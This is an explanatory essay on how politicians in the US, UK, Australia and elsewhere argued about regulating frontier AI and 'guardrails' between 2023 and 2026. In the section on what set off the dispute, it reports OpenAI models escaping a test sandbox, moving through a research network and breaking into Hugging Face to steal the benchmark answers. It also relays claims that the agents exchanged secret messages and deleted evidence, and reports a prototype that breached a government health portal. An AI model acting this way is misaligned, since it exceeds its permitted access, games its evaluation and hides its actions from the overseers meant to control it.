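# Guardrails or speed: how political leaders argue about regulating AI, 2023 to 2026

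## Background: the positions and the dispute of September 2026

Since 2023, national politicians have disagreed about what governments should do about the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Some want binding rules on the companies that build them, some want slower development, and some want neither. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, and the president of the United States refused. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

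Donald Trump replied on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, according to a Reuters report in CP24, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Trump rejects new AI guardrails* (2026). In this dispute, a guardrail is any limit or safeguard placed on AI, and politicians use the word for very different things.

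### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so leaders who used the term in different years were referring to different systems. In 2023, as Amodei recalls, frontier models could not yet act coherently as agents (carry out tasks in the world on their own), but by 2026 they could.

Alignment is the match between a machine's objectives and human values. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, treats alignment as the central challenge of advanced AI. A misaligned system, which may be very competent, pursues something other than what people wanted, such as a high test score when its developers wanted an honest attempt.

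Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Experts define it more or less strictly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter definition because it leaves out everything short of catastrophe. A few days in which a company cannot direct its own models might well count under the EU's wording, but none of the incidents described below meets the stricter definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*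 adds that people could also lose control through the disruption AI causes, without any machine having gained it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement, but sources differ on how much involvement the term allows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. It reserved the term for AI that builds better AI "without any human involvement" and called that prospect highly uncertain. The passage is in the committee transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Amodei also applies the term to AI's growing contribution to the next generation of AI, which is already under way. The trade site SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), called recursive self-improvement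 hypothetical. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the institute also wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence of faster development as a result. It left open whether AI will eventually do this work without humans.

Framing means choosing words that lead people to judge an issue by one aspect of it. When Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", he framed AI as a contest with China, in which slowing down means losing. Ten days earlier, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had written that a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds people in nearly every field) beyond human control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or a Chinese one. In that frame, an American lead offers little protection. The two audiences can reach opposite conclusions even if neither man said anything false.

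### Two questions that often pass for one

Whether frontier AI should be subject to binding rules and whether its development should slow down are separate questions. Reporters combined them when they asked Trump, at his golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or be more regulated. Trump also combined them in his reply. He spoke of keeping ahead of China, then conceded that "we could put guardrails", and then talked about the people raising the subject.

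Whether to regulate AI and whether to slow it down are separate questions. A government can require every frontier model to pass outside tests before release and still be content for models that pass to arrive as fast as before. Companies could also conceivably agree to slow down without a law. Amodei's plan begins with a step that Anthropic took alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. But he also wants governments to require this of Anthropic's competitors, and he concedes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. Support for slowing down without rules is therefore hard to maintain, and none of the politicians discussed below takes that position.

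The two positions overlap somewhat. A test that takes three months delays a release by up to three months, and after a security failure in July OpenAI tightened its own controls "at the cost of research velocity". A leader who asks for mandatory testing therefore accepts some delay, even if no one says so, whereas people who want slower development are asking for the delay itself.

Supporters of delay disagree about how much is needed. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can catch up, without stopping development. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a time, or until certain conditions are met.

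### The range of positions

On 14 September 2026, Trump argued for speed with no new rules. He claimed that existing presidential power is enough, and as proof he said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This argument is about who should have discretion and does not depend on AI being harmless, although Trump had argued the day before that the dangers would not materialise.

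Speed with security checks lets companies develop as fast as they can while the state checks the results for threats such as hacking. The nearest example is also in Trump's post of 14 September, where he rejects new rules but defends a power to step in against a particular company. Reporting his boast about Anthropic, the Associated Press, in The New Indian Express, noted that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk and that Anthropic had faced a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models.

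On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and 21 other leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, which includes mandatory testing before deployment. The signatories noted warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace the management of risk, but they did not ask for slower development. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had made a similar choice in July when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A company could comply with it without slowing development.

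It is harder to find a head of government who argued for agreed pacing. Its clearest advocates in September were company executives and researchers. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, probably came closest. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) wrote in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report of 23 September, that he had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Those constraints could include limits on the rate of progress, or they could be ordinary safety standards, in which case Carney should be grouped with Stubb, whose call he signed.

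Sanders wants two separate measures, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. He argued for the pause on 3 September in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026). The bill he unveiled later that month would halt advanced development until new federal safety rules are in place, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill would also ban superintelligence.

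Congress had not agreed on any of this. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that members of both parties were negotiating in the Senate Commerce Committee, with OpenAI the most supportive of the talks. Other lawmakers responded to Amodei's essay by going further than he had, calling for a ban on superintelligence and laws making companies liable for harm, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). The Associated Press, in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), wrote that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington".

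### What set off the dispute

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, for use in securing their own software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Such a warning can look like advertising, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's public warnings about AI risk have brought accusations of hype.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were and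 reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI (2026) reported that the breach happened while it was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages, which an internal server fetched for them. They found a flaw unknown to the server's maker, used it to get out of the test environment, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and deactivated the prototype.

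OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that guard its public products. A customer's model would have had both safeguards. But the exercises did not call for an attack on Hugging Face, and the isolation of the test environment, which was supposed to hold, failed. OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-outs by their models about a week apart, so the problem was not limited to one firm.

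People who agreed on these facts described them very differently. OpenAI wrote of models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Sanders, drawing on investigators' later findings, told his readers that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and deleted evidence, and that none had alerted a human. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared a more capable swarm with the same disposition, which he thought could exist within 6 to 12 months. The July attack supports only the part of this forecast that concerns disposition.

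The third event was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that, in the most aggressive scenarios, "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

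People questioned Coxon's motives at once, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and talk of world-changing power can raise a valuation. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher price. That answers the charge of self-interest fairly well, but it doesn't show whether his dates are right, and his warning rested more on an insider's judgement than on any new measurement. On American television on 13 September, he asked for international coordination and said that without it the United States would only run the same race with China. China's foreign ministry had no interest in slowing down either, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American warnings "fearmongering".

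### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak sets up what is now the AI Security Institute.
- 20 January 2025: On his first day back in office, Trump revokes President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
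- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.
- 16 to 23 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, OpenAI identifies them as its own, and Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- 12 to 14 September 2026: Amodei asks for slower development, and Trump rejects the idea twice.
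- 21 September 2026: Stubb, Carney and 20 other leaders and ministers call for mandatory testing of frontier models.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders unveils his bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham tells a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI and proposes four international guardrails, which his office publishes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
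- 1 December 2026: Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He grants that the experts' fears may be misplaced and says he would "rather be safe than sorry", as reported by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

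## What politicians mean by guardrails

Almost every politician in the September dispute favoured some kind of guardrails. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States could put them in place, then added, "We can do this and that" (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). The same day Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, asked both parties for "some real guardrails before AI goes off the rails". Neither man said what the guardrails would be. Coons had helped introduce a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which might expose dangers but would not itself limit any model.

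The metaphor may explain some of the word's popularity. A guardrail keeps a car on the road without affecting its speed, so a politician can ask for guardrails without taking a side on whether AI development should slow down. "Guardrails" also sounds friendlier to business than "regulation". Politicians and governments have used the word to mean at least six different things.

### Six uses of the word

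| Sense | Example | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters inside a product | June 2023: Senator Chuck Schumer doubts that companies will install safeguards unprompted | The company, for as long as it chooses | The company | The company repairs the filter, and anyone harmed might sue |
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023: seven companies make promises to the White House | The companies that promised | Nobody | Bad publicity |
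| Legal duties on developers | July 2026: Illinois enacts its AI Safety Measures Act | Developers of frontier models | State officials | Whatever penalties the law provides |
| Checks before release | September 2024: Australia proposes compulsory testing before sale | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | A regulator, which Australia had yet to choose | In principle, the product stays off the market |
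| The judgment of those in office | September 2026: Trump offers a strong president as the only guardrail needed | Any company the president singles out | The president | Whatever the president decides |
| Minimum terms between rival states | November 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping discuss joint guardrails | The governments that agree | Each government, on its own territory | The other side may stop complying |

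A product filter is software that makes a model refuse certain requests, or that stops a dangerous answer from reaching the user. The company that installs it can leave it out, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the July breach. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's technology advisory council, argued that companies already have good reason to be careful, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He also argued that they need no government permission to slow down. But lawsuits come after the damage, and a court would have to agree that the developer was to blame for what someone else did with its model.

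In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises that included security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and investment in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The tests were to include red-teaming, in which people attack or misuse a system to find its weak points. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that independent experts would do some of this work, with particular attention to biological and cyber risks. It also notes that many AI companies were already red-teaming, so this promise may not have changed much. A company could also keep its promise to test a model and still release it after a bad result.

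Australia's government called such promises "voluntary guardrails", and in January 2024 it reported a broad consensus that they were not enough to prevent harm. The finding appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees to it. The Illinois law requires developers of frontier models to publish frameworks that explain how they comply with industry safety standards and what their software can do, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A company under this duty can still decide when to release a model. A compulsory check before release limits that choice only if someone has the power to block the release. If a government can test a model but cannot stop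 its sale, the only consequence for the company is publicity.

Relying on the president's judgment lets him respond within days to a danger no legislature foresaw. But a company cannot look up in advance what he will object to, and the next president may object to something else.

Between rival states, a guardrail is a minimum condition that both sides accept while they compete. Schumer's version in 2023 was more one-sided. He wanted the United States to develop guardrails "that align with democracy" and encourage other nations to use them, because he feared that China's Communist Party would otherwise set the rules. Burnham's four proposed guardrails are also international, but no court can make the most powerful governments keep to such conditions.

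### From Biden and Schumer to the governors

Joe Biden's administration went from seeking promises to imposing legal requirements within months. In May 2023 he told AI executives that their companies were responsible for the safety of their products, according to WilmerHale. The voluntary commitments followed in July. On 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers of models above certain capability thresholds to report to the government. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump revoked this one as soon as he returned to office.

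In Congress, the main advocate of guardrails in 2023 was Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader. On 21 June he presented his "SAFE Innovation" framework at a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, (democratic) foundations and explainability, which means that users can find out why a system gave a particular answer. The text of the speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, uses the word "guardrails" six times, with different meanings. Schumer applied it to safeguards that companies add themselves, measures that keep American advances away from foreign adversaries and criminals, rules on "how AI is developed, audited, and deployed", and the norms he hoped other countries would adopt.

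Schumer argued for turning the first of these into law. Companies might not install guardrails, he said, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so". Safeguards cost money and can make a product less useful, so a company that adopts them alone risks losing customers to one that does not. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. He also argued that guardrails would help innovation, because the public will hold AI back if it thinks AI is unsafe. He gave no evidence for this, though Australia's government later made a similar claim, that businesses were slower to adopt AI because public trust was low.

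The framework contained no bill. Schumer planned a series of "AI Insight Forums" for the autumn, where developers, critics and labour representatives would argue in front of senators. Axios (2023) pointed out that committee chairs would still have to propose legislation afterwards. *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, took his call for an "all-of-the-above approach" as a sign that a lot of AI regulation could be coming.

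More than three years later, Congress was still having much the same debate. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted immediate action to slow AI development until stronger protections were in place, according to ABC7 New York's *AI safety debate intensifies after new warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that safeguards were needed but warned against losing ground to China. He told the companies they had a "corporate responsibility" to make sure their products were safe, which is very close to what Biden had told executives in May 2023. Kevin Hassett, who directs Trump's National Economic Council, thought another voluntary guardrail, Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators examine Anthropic's models, could be an example for the private sector.

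State governors had moved faster than Congress. When JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, signed the AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, he said the choice was between agreeing on "thoughtful guardrails" that would serve both companies and the public, and letting a few companies escape accountability. Capitol News Illinois reported that the act follows similar bills in California and New York. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which they considered enough to create a national standard in practice without Congress. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar, and blamed their failure to do so on special interests that profit from an unregulated industry.

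Even in Illinois, "guardrails" refers to more than one kind of law. Pluribus News' *Pritzker signs bills to establish AI guardrails* reports on an earlier set of bills. The most important one protects workers from discrimination by AI systems used in employment decisions and makes employers disclose when they use AI to hire or promote. A company could break that law with a crude program for sorting job applications, whereas the 2026 act covers only developers of the most advanced and costly models.

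### Australia's ten mandatory guardrails

Australia's government attached the word to a detailed list, dropped the list, and then brought part of it back under another name. In September 2024 the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, published the proposals paper. Australians knew that AI could do great things, he said, but wanted protections "if things go off the rails", as quoted in ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*, an article from an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to:

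1. publish an accountability process, with a strategy for complying with the rules;
2. run a process for identifying and reducing risks;
3. protect their systems and keep track of the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before putting them on the market, and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people could oversee a system and step in;
6. tell people when AI was making decisions about them, talking to them or producing what they saw;
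7. give those affected a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders could use to check compliance;
10. assess and certify that they had complied.

Some of these duties were stricter than others. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to run adversarial tests for dangerous capabilities, but labelling AI-generated content would have required only "best efforts", because techniques for detecting it were immature. The department also accepted that live human supervision can be impractical or make a system less reliable. In those cases, a person would have needed to be able to review and reverse the system's decisions later.

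The proposed rules would have reached ordinary employers as well as technology companies, because a deployer was anyone who supplied or used an AI system to provide a product or service. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would have counted as high-risk, but a tool that fills in payroll forms probably would not. The department also proposed to cover every general-purpose model, arguing that nobody can foresee all their uses. Most of the highly capable models came from abroad, so Australia would have been regulating mainly foreign developers.

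In 2024 Australia's "mandatory" guardrails were still a consultation document, with no regulator and no penalties. The department offered three options for putting them into law: adding them to existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that amended the others, or writing a single AI act for the whole economy. Enforcement and liability would depend on the choice.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), which had taken part in the government's expert group, urged ministers to adopt the guardrails quickly so that they would be in place before the next election.

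The Australian government did not adopt mandatory guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended against them in an interim report. The Commission preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology because it feared that new ones would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The National AI Plan of December 2025 took the same approach. Labor rejected the standalone legislation that Husic, by then a former minister, had pushed for, and set aside 29.9 million Australian dollars for an AI Safety Institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

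The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, gives three reasons: that Australia already has strong laws that can apply to AI, that existing regulators know their own sectors best, and that the government can act against particular harms as they emerge. It also promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. The chapter does not use the word "guardrails". MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a law firm's briefing, described the policy as light-touch and seemingly designed to speed up investment and innovation.

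The plan did not explain why the government's earlier findings no longer applied. Fifteen months before, the department had called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal". Other experts disagreed about the decision's merits in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. One critic compared it to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as generate text. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed it, because AI has such varied uses that she thought looking for gaps in existing law was wiser than writing a new code. Her argument is strongest for CV scanners and medical software, which discrimination law and medical regulators already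 cover, and weaker for a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector.

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, partly changed direction. In a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, he announced national standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Most of the firm obligations he described were for large data centres, which would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, pay their full share of connection costs and minimise their water use. He also promised that the law would leave artists in control of whether AI companies could train on their work. He did not want to "press pause", and warned that trying to legislate for every risk could cost Australia investment. White & Case called the speech a significant shift, while ADM+S described a decision to rely on softer standards and not to introduce mandatory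 guardrails. Both descriptions are fair, because Albanese proposed compulsory rules for data centres but few for AI models.

Albanese went further after a security breach in June, when an OpenAI prototype got around its restrictions during training and broke into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced legislation and a new regulator. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties, Xinhua's *Australia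 to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI cyber breaches, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

These duties are narrower than the ten of 2024 but suit the June breach better. The prototype was still in training, so a test before sale would have come too late, and none of the ten guardrails required companies to report incidents to the government. But nothing Albanese announced that day would help a job applicant challenge a rejection by software, as the seventh guardrail would have. The government has not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It also still worries about investment, a concern that helped end the first attempt. The Queenslander's *Good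 cop, bad cop* (2026) described ministers as trying to punish unsafe companies without discouraging them from investing.

### Hard cases

The temporary ban on one of Anthropic's models raises the question of whether a ban on a single company's model is a guardrail. It is if a guardrail means any limit or safeguard placed on AI, but most people who ask for guardrails would probably hesitate to accept this, because they have in mind something that applies to everyone. The ban enforces a general rule if a second company could avoid the same ban by passing a known test. If nobody can tell the second company what to do, the ban is a decision about one company, and it is a guardrail only in the sense that an official's judgment can be one.

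A moratorium on building data centres is harder to classify. Governments might impose one to save water, keep electricity cheap or protect a neighbourhood, and a model trained elsewhere would be as dangerous as before. Albanese's data-centre rules are similar, even though he announced them as standards for AI, because a model that runs on solar power can still break into a health portal. If a country that hosted much of the world's computing power stopped building data centres in order to restrain AI, that would limit AI, but mainly its pace. It makes sense to call a moratorium a guardrail only when it is meant to restrain AI and has some prospect of doing so.

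A promise that nobody enforces can still do some good. If Anthropic lets outside evaluators examine its models, the evaluators may find a real flaw even if no law requires this access. A kept promise is therefore a safeguard, but the public cannot ensure that the company will go on keeping it, especially when a competitor gets ahead. The Australian government's undertaking that it "will not hesitate to intervene" was weaker still, because it did not oblige any company to do anything and left ministers to decide what would count as a reason to act.

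### Whether the word commits anyone to anything

The obvious complaint about "guardrails" is that politicians risk nothing by supporting them. Trump, Coons, Pritzker and OpenAI have all used the word approvingly, but a voter can learn almost nothing from that about what any of them would require of a company. Coons asked for "real" guardrails, which suggests he thought some of the others were not real. The vagueness also makes it easier to retreat. A leader who promised guardrails can point to almost anything as evidence of keeping the promise, while one who promised an independent test before release has visibly broken it if no test takes place.

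A vague word like "guardrails" can help people who disagree begin talking. If Schumer had opened in 2023 with a licensing bill, Republicans and companies could have rejected it immediately. Instead, he formed a group with one other Democrat and two Republicans, and said opposing views would be welcome at his forums. The R Street Institute's reaction showed that the word did not reassure everyone, but using it allowed Schumer to invite people who would not have come to discuss a particular law.

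The value of this defence depends on whether anyone then writes a specific text. Schumer's forums did not lead Congress to agree on comprehensive rules. Australia had a text, but the government abandoned it even though an industry association wanted it adopted quickly. Illinois has the best case for using the word "guardrails". Its legislators worked from bills that California and New York had already produced, and Pritzker had a finished act in front of him when he talked about "thoughtful guardrails". That same week, OpenAI praised the state's "new guardrails for advanced AI models" in its own Daily Herald article, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. The company may have welcomed the act because it found the duties light, but it and the governor were at least talking about the same law, which anyone could read.

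## From safety to opportunity: official wording from 2023 to mid-2026

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI might wipe out humanity. Rishi Sunak said the same in London six weeks later. Both quoted the sentence "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Both leaders also wanted an expert panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

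Seventeen months after her warning, von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure and said in Paris that Europe could "truly lead the race" in industrial uses of AI. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab treated her speech as part of a general shift among policymakers.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

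In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) described the dangers of AI from the more familiar to the most extreme. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and could help terrorists and fraudsters. In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this last risk, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But he thought leaders had to act on even an unlikely danger if its consequences would be serious enough, especially when the developers themselves were warning of it.

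Sunak then announced that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He said that his government presumed in favour of innovation, and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not fully understand. Instead, he set up the AI Safety Institute so that the state could learn to test AI itself. Only the developers were checking their models at the time, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". The institute would examine new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, but it had no power to demand a model or block a release, and depended on access that companies had agreed to provide.

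Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called Sunak's view of how well people understood AI "overly bleak", because researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI works and to map its risks. Sunak's argument is a fair objection to detailed technical standards, which might be obsolete or misguided within a year. It is weaker against a law obliging companies to hand over new models for testing, because legislators would not need to understand the models first and could learn about them from the tests.

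Sunak was enthusiastic about AI before he warned of its risks. In his June 2023 *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he spoke of "a moment of huge opportunity" and the need to act quickly to keep Britain among the world's technology capitals. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, contrasted his activity abroad on AI's future risks with his light-touch approach at home.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had invited China despite some objections, and it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They worried about both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment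 with human intent", meaning AI systems that don't do what people intend. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

In the same document, the governments recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. They "encouraged" developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and "resolved" to support research. None of them committed to passing a law. The declaration is therefore evidence that the United States, China and the EU could agree on a description of the danger in 2023, but not that they were willing to give anything up to avoid it.

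### Biden's order and the Seoul summit

Biden went further than Sunak. His executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. It required developers of the largest models to submit reports that included their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release a model, even after a bad result. The order also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI and to protect workers and consumers. The White House deputy chief of staff claimed that no government had ever acted more forcefully to make AI safe (cited in Norris, *Rishi won’t rush to regulate*).

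The administration discussed everyday and catastrophic harms under the same heading. In March 2024, Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters that leaders had a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from potential harm while making sure everyone could enjoy AI's benefits (The White House, 2024). This broad notion of safety gave the policy many supporters. It also let people who objected to one part, such as the measures on bias, attack the whole policy.

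Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what level of risk they would stop developing or deploying a model. The promise was voluntary, but it was more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration. Several governments also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. The leaders called their joint text a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", so safety was already only one of three aims in the title.

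### January 2025

Starmer, who had replaced Sunak in July 2024, published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He recommended a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power by 2030 and special zones where data centres could get planning permission faster. He also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, so the plan mostly changed the government's emphasis. But Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and Starmer's policy centred on growth instead.

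The American reversal was sharper. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January and soon issued one of his own to "enhance America's leadership" in AI. At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he boasted of having "terminated Joe Biden's order on woke AI" on his first day, according to The New World's *Trump goes all in on AI*. That description might fit the order's provisions on discrimination, but it doesn't fit the reporting rules for the largest models, which ended at the same time and had nothing to do with a chatbot's political opinions. In the same speech, Trump acknowledged that AI had potential "for peril, as well as for progress", but said this was no reason to retreat.

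### The Paris summit

By the time leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit. Its declaration, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, differs from the Bletchley declaration in the topics it mentions.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
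| Risks singled out | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Worst case | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| Developers of the most capable models | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A mention of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Jobs and energy | Passing mentions | Observatories to study the effects on both |

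The word "safe" still appears in the Paris text, usually in a list with words such as "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety but did not mention the international scientific report on AI safety that had come out of the Bletchley process that winter. The Paris declaration did, however, give more attention than its predecessor to other important issues. Poorer countries had good reason to care more about access to computing power than about models they could not afford to build, and governments had barely discussed AI's use of electricity at the earlier summits.

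Macron gave different messages on the two days. On the first evening, he announced €109 billion of investment in France to an audience of investors and company founders, and said that Europe had to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He promised to build data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a clear deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge, and told the audience, "Let's rush." He left regulation for the next day's session with heads of government.

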